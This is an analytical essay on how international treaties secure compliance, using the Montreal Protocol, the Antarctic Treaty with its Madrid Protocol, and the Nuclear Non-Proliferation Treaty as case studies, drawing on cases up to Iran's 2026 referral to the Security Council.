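The Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. Barrett and Dannenberg think this threshold was chosen with the tipping point in mind. Counting consumption makes more sense than counting countries, because an outsider's losses depend on the size of the markets that close to it.

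From 1990, parties could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export these chemicals to them. The parties also banned imports from non-parties of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. They considered extending the ban to goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, but experts advised that this was impractical. A non-party could avoid the restrictions by showing that it followed the same controls as the parties.

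Threats to restrict trade are often not credible because the restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the Protocol's threat was credible mainly because of leakage, the movement of production from countries with controls to countries without them. Parties closing their own CFC plants did not want new ones to open abroad and supply their customers, so they had reason to block the trade anyway. The Protocol also limits leakage by controlling both each party's production and its consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports.

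According to Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the parties have never had to impose the trade restrictions, because the threat was enough. Barrett had earlier warned that the restrictions might breach world trade rules against discrimination, but no country had brought a complaint. *How to Enforce Climate Agreements with Trade Measures* notes that the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which covers greenhouse gases, also uses trade restrictions in this way.

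The model treats all countries as identical, but in 1987 poorer countries used few CFCs, had contributed little to the damage and expected to need many more refrigerators. The Protocol gave developing countries a ten-year grace period if they consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person per year. The grace period did not satisfy China or India, whose large home markets made them less vulnerable to trade restrictions than a small exporter would be.

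In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries hold half the seats on its executive committee. China joined the Protocol in 1991 and India in 1992.

Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, explains that payments ensured developing countries would be no worse off under the treaty than without one, while trade restrictions made staying out worse than joining. The payments also made the threat of restrictions look fair, because poor countries did not have to choose between losing trade and bearing costs they could not afford.

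But the Fund created a new free-rider problem, because each rich country would prefer the others to pay. Rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, and the Fund now also covers HFCs under the Kigali Amendment. Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) counts 91 countries with approved first-stage plans, worth $174.5 million. The treaty's expert panel estimated that the Fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million in November 2026. That is little more than half of the panel's lowest estimate. If the gap persists, developing countries may have to delay some cuts or pay a larger share of the cost themselves.

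### Few producers, and substitutes they could sell

Barrett acknowledges in a 2008 article that ozone was an unusually favourable problem. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through deaths from skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. The firms that made CFCs were also best placed to make the substitutes.

The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In the early 1980s it argued that the science did not justify new rules, and it had largely shelved its research on substitutes. In September 1986, a year before governments signed the Protocol, it said it would support international limits. In March 1988, after an international panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well, it promised to stop making CFCs.

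DuPont had commercial reasons to prefer an international treaty. A ban in the United States alone would have left European competitors free to sell CFCs elsewhere. Substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs were still on sale. Global limits would create a market for substitutes, in which a large chemical company could expect to do well. The scientific evidence was also getting stronger, so these incentives don't prove that profit drove DuPont's decision to support a treaty. But because DuPont changed its position before the treaty existed, its support helps explain why governments could agree on one.

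The treaty then gave manufacturers a reason to keep looking for substitutes. Barrett's 2009 report describes a panel, with members from the affected industries, that advises the parties on which substitutes are ready. Once a good substitute exists, the parties can phase out the old chemical, so a firm that invents a substitute can expect customers.

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that the Protocol would bring the United States long-run benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion for the same cost. Forecasts of cancer deaths so far ahead are very uncertain, but even if the benefits of acting alone had been fifty times smaller, they would still have exceeded the cost.

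The Montreal Protocol doesn't fit the worked example, in which every country loses by acting alone. Barrett recognised this in 1998, writing that the benefits of a ban were so large relative to the costs that every industrial country would have wanted one even if no other country adopted it. He thought the hard part was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

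### Dealing with violations

The 1987 text left the treatment of violations for later, and the parties adopted a permanent non-compliance procedure in 1992. A case can start when one party raises concerns about another, when the secretariat notices a problem in the data that parties must report each year, or when a party admits that it cannot comply. An Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each of five regions, examines the case and looks for a solution. It makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all the parties, which decides what to do.

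The meeting can offer technical or financial help, issue a caution, or suspend a party's rights under the treaty, including its right to trade in controlled chemicals as a party. In practice it usually asks the party for a plan with dated targets and tracks whether the party meets them. The procedure suits governments that want to comply but lack money or administrative capacity, and many cases have involved such governments.

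Russia was a harder case because it announced in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending CFC production. The parties accepted a delay but limited which countries could buy Russian CFCs. International donors paid to help close Russia's CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. Barrett describes the threat to restrict Russia's trade as more implicit than explicit, and says it worked. The donors' money probably mattered too, and a single case can't show how much each contributed.

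### The CFC-11 emissions

The most serious test of compliance came after production of CFC-11, a chemical used mainly to make insulating foam, had officially ended. Developing countries had to stop producing it by 2010, fourteen years after industrial countries, and by then the parties were reporting almost no production.

In May 2018 the atmospheric chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25 per cent. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but the team could not plausibly explain so large an increase by leaks alone and suspected new production.

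Their measurements also showed roughly where the CFC-11 was coming from. The difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. At a station in Hawaii, air rich in CFC-11 also contained other industrial gases typical of eastern Asia.

Two further investigations pointed to China. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted to using CFC-11 in foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined wind models with readings from stations in South Korea and Japan, which are close enough to detect polluted air from China. They estimated that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global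 increase. Too few stations cover the rest of the world to show where the remainder came from.

Chinese authorities inspected foam manufacturers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly the level of 2008–2012, and emissions from eastern China returned to their earlier level. The parties asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate but never imposed trade restrictions or formally found China in non-compliance.

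The violation stopped quickly once outsiders could show where it was happening, though China's own interest in controlling its factories may have mattered more than fear of penalties. The treaty's formal system missed the violation because it relies on governments' reports, and a government won't report production that it doesn't know about or wants to hide. The discovery depended on scientists who were measuring the air for research.

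That kind of monitoring is now at risk. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The most recent detailed figures are encouraging. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, on 29 September, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tonnes for 1990–2010.

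The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of a trend because weather affects it. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the shape of the 2026 hole to a strong and persistent polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. Full recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

### Did the treaty cause the cuts?

None of this proves that the Protocol changed what states did. Governments might have decided to cut CFCs for their own reasons, then signed a treaty that recorded their plans. If so, compliance was nearly perfect because the treaty required little beyond what they already intended to do.

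Some evidence supports this view. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, nine years before the Protocol, and by its own estimates, cutting CFCs was worth the cost even if other countries did not. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) studied CFC emission cuts by 61 countries between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty required any. The pattern matched what economists would expect from countries acting in their own interest, and Murdoch and Sandler suggested that the Protocol may have been more symbolic than cooperative. But governments negotiated and signed the treaty during those years, so some of the early cuts could have been preparation for it.

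Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion. They used data from about 30 countries for 1976 to 1988 to estimate how CFC production changed as countries grew richer without a treaty in force. Production rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, and then fell. From this relationship, they projected that without the Protocol, world production would have tripled over the next fifty years.

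A projection from those thirteen years can't fully account for later events. The ozone hole became known only in 1985, and cheaper substitutes might have spread to poorer countries without a treaty, though perhaps much later. Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) face the same difficulty. They simulated a world without controls and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would disappear by 2065, but they assumed that use of the chemicals would grow by 3 per cent a year. That comes close to assuming that the treaty caused the fall in use.

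The two sides mostly describe different countries, so they disagree less than they seem to. Murdoch and Sandler's account is most convincing for rich states, which had the most to gain from early cuts and had companies that could supply substitutes. Swanson and Mason's turning point was far above the income of most developing countries, so the growth they forecast comes largely from countries where the treaty provided money and applied trade pressure.

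Research on the timing of ratification suggests that the trade restrictions did put pressure on countries to join. Ulrich Wagner (2015), cited by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that early ratifications caused other countries to ratify because of these restrictions. The tipping-point model predicts this pattern. Ordinary free-riding would produce the opposite, because each new member makes staying out more attractive.

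It is harder to tell how much the trade restrictions contributed and how much the Fund did. The import ban began in 1990, the year the parties created the Fund, and the export ban began in 1993. China and India joined between those dates. They had refused to join without funding, which they got, but they also knew that a growing share of the world market would soon be closed to them if they stayed out.

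## Agreeing on restraint before the stakes grow: the Antarctic Treaty

The twelve states that negotiated the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 had much less to give up than the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who had to close down an existing industry. Nobody was mining Antarctica, and hardly anyone had found a military use for it. Their problem was that they disagreed about who owned the continent.

Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom had each claimed part of Antarctica, and the Argentine, British and Chilean claims overlapped. In 1952 Argentine forces fired over the heads of a British party at Hope Bay, on the Antarctic Peninsula. The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the claims. The Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020) notes that the United States and Russia still maintain a "basis of claim", meaning they reserve the right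 to make their own claims.

### How the treaty works

The military ban covers tests of any weapon, but states may use soldiers and military equipment to support research. Any consultative party can send observers to any station at any time and can fly over any part of the continent. Parties must also announce their expeditions, stations and military personnel in advance. New measures take effect only when every consultative party approves them. In practice, these parties decide by consensus at their meetings, so a proposal passes if none of them formally objects.

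Article IV of *The Antarctic Treaty* deals with the territorial claims without settling any of them. A state that joins does not give up its claim or its grounds for a future one, and it does not have to recognise anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nothing a state does in Antarctica can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an existing one.

Australia, for example, claims about 42 per cent of the continent, and only four other countries accept its claim. In the 1950s the Soviet Union built research stations inside that area. Without a treaty, Australia would have had reason to protest, since tolerating the stations might suggest that it did not govern the territory. The Soviet Union could have cited years of occupation as grounds for its own claim. Under Article IV the stations have no legal effect on ownership, so Australia can tolerate them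 without weakening its claim, and Russia can run them without recognizing that claim.

Article VIII deals with a practical side of the same dispute. It makes inspectors and exchange scientists subject only to their own country's jurisdiction, so nobody has to decide which country's law applies to them at the stations they visit.

If the treaty ended, the freeze on territorial claims would end too and the old disputes would reopen. This gives both claimants and non-claimants a reason to keep the treaty. NTI's *Antarctic Treaty* adds that the later conventions on seals and marine life also commit their members to Article IV.

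### Why restraint was cheap in 1959

The simplest explanation for the treaty's success is that it required little of its members. Antarctica was far from any likely battlefield and expensive to supply, and nobody knew of a mineral deposit there worth mining. Each superpower mainly wanted to keep the other from using the continent militarily, and a ban achieved that without either having to give up much. In Barrett's example of a pollution treaty, every country gains by breaking its promise while the others keep theirs. By contrast, a state that secretly fortified part of Antarctica in 1960 would have gained a costly base with little to attack or defend.

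The treaty's text fits this explanation. Whaling was the main Antarctic industry in 1959, and Article VI leaves states' rights on the high seas untouched, so whaling could continue.

If cheapness is the whole explanation, the treaty should come under strain once the continent seems worth exploiting.

### The minerals convention and the Madrid Protocol

In the 1970s oil prices rose sharply, and in 1973 a research ship drilling in the Ross Sea found traces of natural gas. The consultative parties agreed to hold off mining while they worked out rules for it. After six years of negotiation, they adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities in June 1988. It would have kept every area closed to mining until the parties agreed by consensus to open it. Nineteen states signed the convention, but none ratified it.

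On 22 May 1989 the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, announced that his government would not sign the convention on Antarctic mining. Hawke (1989), in *Transcript of Joint News Conference*, accepted that the convention could be better than nothing, but said that Australia opposed all mining there. His foreign minister, Gareth Evans, explained why Australia could not sign and then block every mine. The convention effectively gave parties a veto, but declaring that Australia would always use it would have contradicted the convention's premise that some mining might be acceptable. International law does not allow a state to join a treaty on a condition that defeats the treaty's purpose.

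The government's motives were mixed. Hawke cited the oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez, which had run aground in Alaska two months earlier. The Strategist's *The Madrid Protocol at 25* records that he went against his officials' advice, under pressure from the opposition leader and others. Pursuit's *When Australia's first environment ambassador helped save Antarctica from mining* describes the campaign as a chance to win support at home. The Australian Treasury had its own objections to the convention, over revenue and subsidies.

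The decision was risky because the moratorium on mining was only meant to last until a minerals convention was in place. If the campaign for a ban had failed, Antarctica might have been left with no rules on mining. Britain and the United States opposed a ban at first, and a British minister told Parliament in July 1989 that his government still intended to ratify the convention (Hansard, 1989). France joined Australia that August. New Zealand set ratification aside in February 1990, and Japan later dropped its support. The convention could not enter into force without the claimant states, so these refusals stopped it.

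Negotiators wrote a replacement, the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty (the Madrid Protocol), in four sessions between November 1990 and October 1991. The United States held out longest because it wanted a way to withdraw. Hawke (1991) reports that the withdrawal terms were the last open question and that President George H. W. Bush accepted a compromise in July 1991. The protocol entered into force in January 1998. It bans all mineral activity except scientific research and requires an environmental assessment before any project on the continent.

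The parties responded to the prospect of mining with a stricter agreement. This is weaker evidence against the interests explanation than it looks, because the stakes had risen mostly in people's expectations. No company had found a deposit it could profitably extract. At the 1989 news conference, the environment minister, Graham Richardson, said the chances of mining depended largely on what was found and on advances in technology. In both 1959 and 1991, governments gave up something they might never have been able to use.

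The episode does show that interests can shift without any change in the resource. The parties spent six years writing rules to permit mining, then banned it within about three years of finishing them. The main changes in between were in public opinion and the position of a few governments.

### What can happen in 2048

Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the mining ban has an expiry date, though many people believe that one or the other expires in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* traces the idea of a "50-year ban" to a misreading of the Protocol's review clause.

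Until January 2048 the consultative parties can amend the Protocol only unanimously. After that, any one of them can call a review conference, where the requirements are different. The text, available as the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Article 25*, sets out these steps for lifting the ban:

1. A majority of all the parties must vote for the amendment, including three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991. That means at least 20 of the 26.
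2. The amendment must include a binding legal regime for deciding whether and how mining may go ahead. The parties would have to negotiate something like the 1988 convention again.
3. Three-quarters of the current consultative parties must ratify it, including all 26 of the 1991 group. Any one of those 26 can therefore stop it.

Under the American compromise at the end of the article, any party may leave the Protocol on two years' notice if the conference adopts an amendment that has not entered into force three years later. A government can't use this exit on its own, since at least 20 of the 1991 group must first vote for the amendment. If they do, a state that refuses to ratify can keep the ban in force, but it can't stop the others from leaving. With a vote in 2048, the first departures could take effect in 2053.

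A state that left would no longer be bound by the mining ban, because the Antarctic Treaty itself doesn't mention mining. Its companies would still have trouble getting secure title to a deposit, since Article IV leaves ownership unresolved.

For now there is little sign of a campaign to lift the ban. The United States led a reaffirmation of it in June 2023, according to Daily Maverick (2024), a South African news outlet that is sceptical of official assurances about 2048. The Antarctic Treaty's own review date, in 1991, passed without a conference.

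### Krill, where the stakes are real

Fishing is a harder test of restraint than mining because Antarctica already has a fishing industry. Companies catch krill, small shrimp-like animals that whales, penguins and seals eat, and process them into fish feed, pet food and dietary supplements. De Augustinis (2026) reports in *China and Norway push to increase krill harvests around Antarctica* that one Norwegian company took 52 per cent of the Southern Ocean catch in the 2025 season.

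The parties acted early here too. *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026) describes the marine conservation convention, in force since 1982, as a response to potential threats from growing commercial interest. The convention's commission, CCAMLR, has 27 members and decides by consensus.

CCAMLR caps the krill catch in the south-west Atlantic at 620,000 tonnes a year. A second rule used to divide the cap among smaller areas, so that the fleet could not take most of it from a few feeding grounds, but in 2024 the members could not agree to renew it. In 2025 the fleet reached the cap for the first time. It did so again on 12 August 2026, and the fishery closed more than three months early (Walters, 2026, *The krill crisis*).

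The danger probably depends more on where the boats fish than on the total catch. The Fish Site, a trade publication, reports that the cap is less than 1 per cent of the estimated 63 million tonnes of krill in the region. The boats were likely to concentrate in the Bransfield and Gerlache straits, where wildlife gathers in large numbers to feed, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025).

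Marine reserves have fared no better. In 2009 CCAMLR promised a network of protected areas across the Southern Ocean, but it has created only two, the second in 2016. Heath (2026), in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica*, reports that the October 2026 meeting was the tenth in a row to end without a new one. China and Russia have repeatedly blocked the main proposals, which cover the Weddell Sea, East Antarctica and the Antarctic Peninsula.

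The deadlock may be loosening. China proposed its own reserve in October 2026, and key members agreed to another round of talks before the 2027 meeting, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026). China and Norway also want larger krill harvests alongside a reserve on the Peninsula, so a trade is conceivable. But no deal has been reached, and Eco News relies heavily on campaigners who have an interest in sounding hopeful.

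### Votes, penguins and suspicious stations

Not all of the current disputes are about money. The consultative parties failed to end a deadlock over voting rights at their meetings in Milan in 2025 and Hiroshima in May 2026. Ferrada explains that the deadlock began with applications from Belarus in 2019 and Canada in 2021. Belarus's support for Russia in the war made its admission politically difficult, while Russia and China questioned whether Canada did enough research in Antarctica. Opposition to one application then made opposition to the other more likely. The official report of the 2024 meeting cited "current political circumstances" for the failure to agree on Belarus, which Ferrada considers the first open acknowledgement of the problem in the record.

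At Hiroshima, a large majority also wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species, but China and Russia opposed this, according to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*. The parties could not agree on a framework for tourism either, although The Strategist puts the number of visitors in the 2024–25 season at about 120,000. Routine work continued, and the *Host Country Communiqué* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists two new protected areas under the Madrid Protocol and revised management plans for thirteen others.

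Some governments and analysts suspect that research stations may be used for military purposes. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, argued that a ground station planned for China's new Qinling base could collect signals intelligence from Australia and New Zealand. In January 2026 the United States inspected sites that included Australian, Chinese, Indian and Russian stations. Inspectors can enter any building, but they can't always tell what a piece of equipment is for, because an antenna that receives scientific data may also have military uses.

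Prospecting is hard to identify for the same reason. Geologists and oil companies both use seismic surveys, and the Madrid Protocol allows them if their purpose is scientific. In 2024 a British parliamentary committee heard concerns that Russian surveys in the Weddell Sea might amount to prospecting. Russia has assured the other parties that the surveys are scientific.

### What consensus protects

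The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the parties fail to agree. The mining ban has no end date, so until 2048 a single consultative party can preserve it by refusing to change it. The rule that spread out krill catches had an end date, so a refusal to renew it ended it. The 620,000-tonne cap remained, and the fishery closed when the fleet reached it. Requiring consensus has therefore helped preserve permanent limits but made it hard to renew temporary ones or add new ones.

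The veto is a serious weakness if the threats to Antarctica are changing. Warming seas, tourism and fishing all call for new rules, and a government that benefits from having no rule can block one indefinitely. Campaigners understandably see the veto as the obstacle. ASOC's *ATCM 2026* (2026), a statement by a coalition of environmental groups, called the pace of decisions at Hiroshima "dangerously slow".

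Majority voting would have had its own risks. Claimant states would have been unlikely to join in 1959 if a majority could later overrule them on matters affecting sovereignty. In 1988 the consultative parties agreed on a convention that could have allowed mining, but Australia and France stopped it by withholding their consent, which it needed to take effect. Under majority rule the convention would probably have entered into force, and the Madrid Protocol might never have replaced it.

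## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: an unequal bargain that most states still prefer

The NPT divides its parties into two classes, whereas the Antarctic Treaty puts the same limits on all its parties. Article IX of the NPT defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, a cutoff that had passed before the treaty existed. Only five states qualify, and they may keep their weapons. Every other state can join only by giving up nuclear weapons, and about 185 have done so.

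### What each side promised

The other states renounce nuclear weapons and agree to let the IAEA check that they don't divert nuclear material from civilian uses. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every party, including the five, to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on nuclear disarmament.

Both rewards for the non-nuclear states have caused problems. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so a state can use its Article IV rights to come close to a weapon. Article VI sets no deadline or numerical targets for disarmament. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must bring disarmament negotiations to a conclusion, not merely hold them, but its opinion was not binding.

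The five nuclear-weapon states clearly gain from the treaty, since they keep their arsenals and face fewer nuclear rivals. Most of the others gave up little by renouncing the bomb because they had no realistic prospect of building one. It is harder to explain why states such as Japan, Germany and Brazil, which could have built one, permanently accepted a lower rank.

### The value of an unarmed rival

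A large part of the answer is that their neighbours made the same promise. Suppose two rival states are each deciding whether to build nuclear weapons. Building them brings a loss of 3, counting money and damaged relations. Being the only one with weapons brings an advantage worth 2, and being the only one without them brings a loss of 5. If both build, the weapons cancel out and each side is left with a loss of 3. These numbers are invented to illustrate the incentives.

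| | Rival stays unarmed | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State stays unarmed | 0 | −5 |
| State arms | 2 − 3 = −1 | −3 |

The state does best by staying unarmed if its rival does, and by arming if its rival arms. Restraint here is self-enforcing, provided each side trusts the other to keep to it. In Barrett's pollution example, by contrast, a country gained by polluting whatever the others did.

Under the payoffs in the table, a state that thinks its rival is unarmed with probability p expects −5(1 − p) from staying unarmed and −p − 3(1 − p) from arming. The two are equal when p is two-thirds, so a state that thinks the probability is lower will arm, even though both states would be better off if neither did. A treaty can supply some of the trust needed to stay unarmed by making the promises mutual and letting outsiders check them.

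Argentina and Brazil fit the pattern. Both had secret enrichment programmes under military governments. In 1991, after civilians had taken over, the two countries opened their nuclear sites to each other's inspectors. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The change of government may have mattered more than the inspections, but neither country had much reason to want a bomb once the other had stopped working towards one.

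The same table shows when restraint fails. A state whose rival is already armed will want to arm, as India did after China's first test in 1964 and Pakistan did after India's in 1974. And if building the bomb cost only 1, a state would gain by arming even against an unarmed rival. The treaty's text does little about either problem.

### Guarantees, export controls and pressure

American alliances address the first problem. The United States promises to defend its NATO allies, Japan, South Korea and Australia, with nuclear weapons if necessary. In the example, a guarantee that cuts the loss from facing an armed rival from 5 to 2 makes staying unarmed the better choice, because losing 2 is better than spending 3 on a bomb. This helps explain why Japan and South Korea have stayed in the treaty even though they have three nuclear-armed neighbours.

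The United States could also threaten to withhold its guarantee. In the 1970s South Korea was working towards a nuclear weapon and planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would put the whole relationship at risk. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and dropped the French deal the next year.

Export controls make nuclear weapons more expensive to build. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to countries that accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. In 2008 they exempted India from this rule at the urging of the United States. India kept its weapons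 and still got much of the trade that the treaty offers to states that give them up.

The two superpowers also worked together, even at bad moments in the Cold War. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the treaty to the negotiating conference in Geneva. Ten years later the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from several governments stopped the test. South Africa built six bombs anyway, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991.

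Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, treat this cooperation between the superpowers as the centre of the system. They argue that the NPT has to be both a grand bargain that states accept willingly and a cartel through which the strong keep weapons from the weak, although people usually describe it as one or the other. Some states will comply only under coercion, and the superpowers can coerce them only by acting together. But coercing every state would take too many resources, so most must find the bargain good enough to accept without pressure. On this account, the superpowers began to collude after early proliferation had disrupted politics inside their alliances.

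To test the theory, Coe and Vaynman compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply, and found the pattern they expected. They conclude that the regime has reduced proliferation substantially, which earlier studies had not found. This conclusion is hard to verify because nobody can observe how many states would have armed without the regime. Enforcement was selective. The United States tolerated Israel's arsenal, and for much of the 1980s it was lenient about Pakistan's programme because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

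If the theory is right, the NPT depends on the great powers continuing to want the same thing, so it is more fragile than its large membership suggests.

### How the parties made the treaty permanent

In 1995 the parties had to decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The United States and its allies wanted it to be permanent. Many developing countries preferred fixed periods, because each renewal would give them a chance to demand disarmament.

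Supporters of permanent extension lobbied capitals for months before the conference opened in New York that April. By early May, more than 100 of the 178 parties had signed on to a Canadian resolution for indefinite extension, enough to win a vote. The conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a vote because dozens of members opposing extension would have weakened the treaty just as it became permanent.

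South Africa, which had credibility because it had given up its own bombs, proposed linking the extension to a set of principles on disarmament and a stronger review process. The principles included agreeing on a nuclear test ban by 1996 and starting talks on a ban on producing bomb material. Arab governments objected to a permanent treaty while Israel stayed outside it. To win them over, the United States, Russia and Britain sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 11 May, the conference adopted the package without a vote.

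The non-nuclear states did not get much of what they had bargained for. Negotiators finished the test ban in 1996, but it is still not in force because nine states that must ratify it have not. Talks on bomb material have produced no treaty, and the Middle East zone does not exist.

The threat to let the treaty lapse was probably weaker than it looked, though critics say the non-nuclear states gave away their only leverage when they gave it up. A state that values the treaty because it keeps its neighbours unarmed would hurt itself by letting it lapse, and the five nuclear-weapon states knew that.

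### North Korea leaves, twice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 under Soviet pressure but did not admit inspectors until 1992. The inspectors soon found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. After the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites, North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the treaty. It cited joint American and South Korean military exercises and what it called the agency's bias.

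The withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. On 11 June, after talks with the United States in New York, North Korea announced that it was suspending the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. Under a deal signed in October 1994, it froze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors.

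On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty immediately. It argued that it had only one day of the three months' notice left to serve, because the rest had already run in 1993.

The NPT has no provision for pausing a notice of withdrawal. If the suspension cancelled the 1993 notice, North Korea had to give notice again and could not have left before April 2003. Some lawyers also doubt that North Korea's letter described extraordinary events related to the treaty, as Article X requires, or that a state already violating its obligations should be able to use the exit clause. The parties have never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. At their meetings since 2003, the chair has held North Korea's nameplate to avoid a decision on whether to display it.

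The legal argument has had little practical effect. The IAEA reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council adopted no sanctions until October 2006, after the country's first nuclear test. Later sanctions were severe, and Russia and China at first voted for them, but North Korea already had the bomb by then. It has now tested six weapons and probably has several dozen.

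North Korea's exit did not lead others to leave. Going by the table, South Korea and Japan had the strongest reason to follow, and both stayed. But they had American security guarantees, so the case is weak evidence of how an unprotected neighbour would react.

### Iran under attack

Iran has been a party to the treaty since 1970. In 2002 an exile group revealed an undeclared Iranian enrichment plant, and between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran with Russian and Chinese support. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's enrichment and lifted most sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits a year later.

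On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined. According to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks, a short step from the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. If enriched further, it could supply ten bombs. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived, though the IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms are at one site.

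Iran's parliament responded with a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), Iran has not let inspectors into any of the sites struck in June 2025.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and hit more nuclear facilities. A ceasefire followed on 8 April, and on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to agree on the nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, expected inspectors to return under the memorandum (Pandey, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*, 2026). They did not, and the deadline passed on 17 August without a deal. By mid-September, Grossi was reporting that inspectors had had virtually no access to Iran's nuclear facilities for six months (Israel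 National News, *IAEA*, 2026).

On 9 September the board referred Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Iran's foreign ministry replied that the supposed non-compliance resulted from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks can't explain the original finding, which came a day before the first bombs fell and concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites that the agency had been investigating for years. They better explain the present lack of access. Iran also argues that routine inspection is "materially impracticable" under continuing attack, according to *Routine nuclear inspections ‘impossible’ amid aggression* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet.

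Russia and China, which had backed sanctions twenty years earlier, voted against the referral and can veto new measures. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) calls the referral largely symbolic for that reason. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts trouble when the great powers disagree on whom to coerce, as they now do. The United States and Israel used force instead, which damaged the enrichment plants but also left inspectors unable to monitor the uranium.

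### Why Iran has not left

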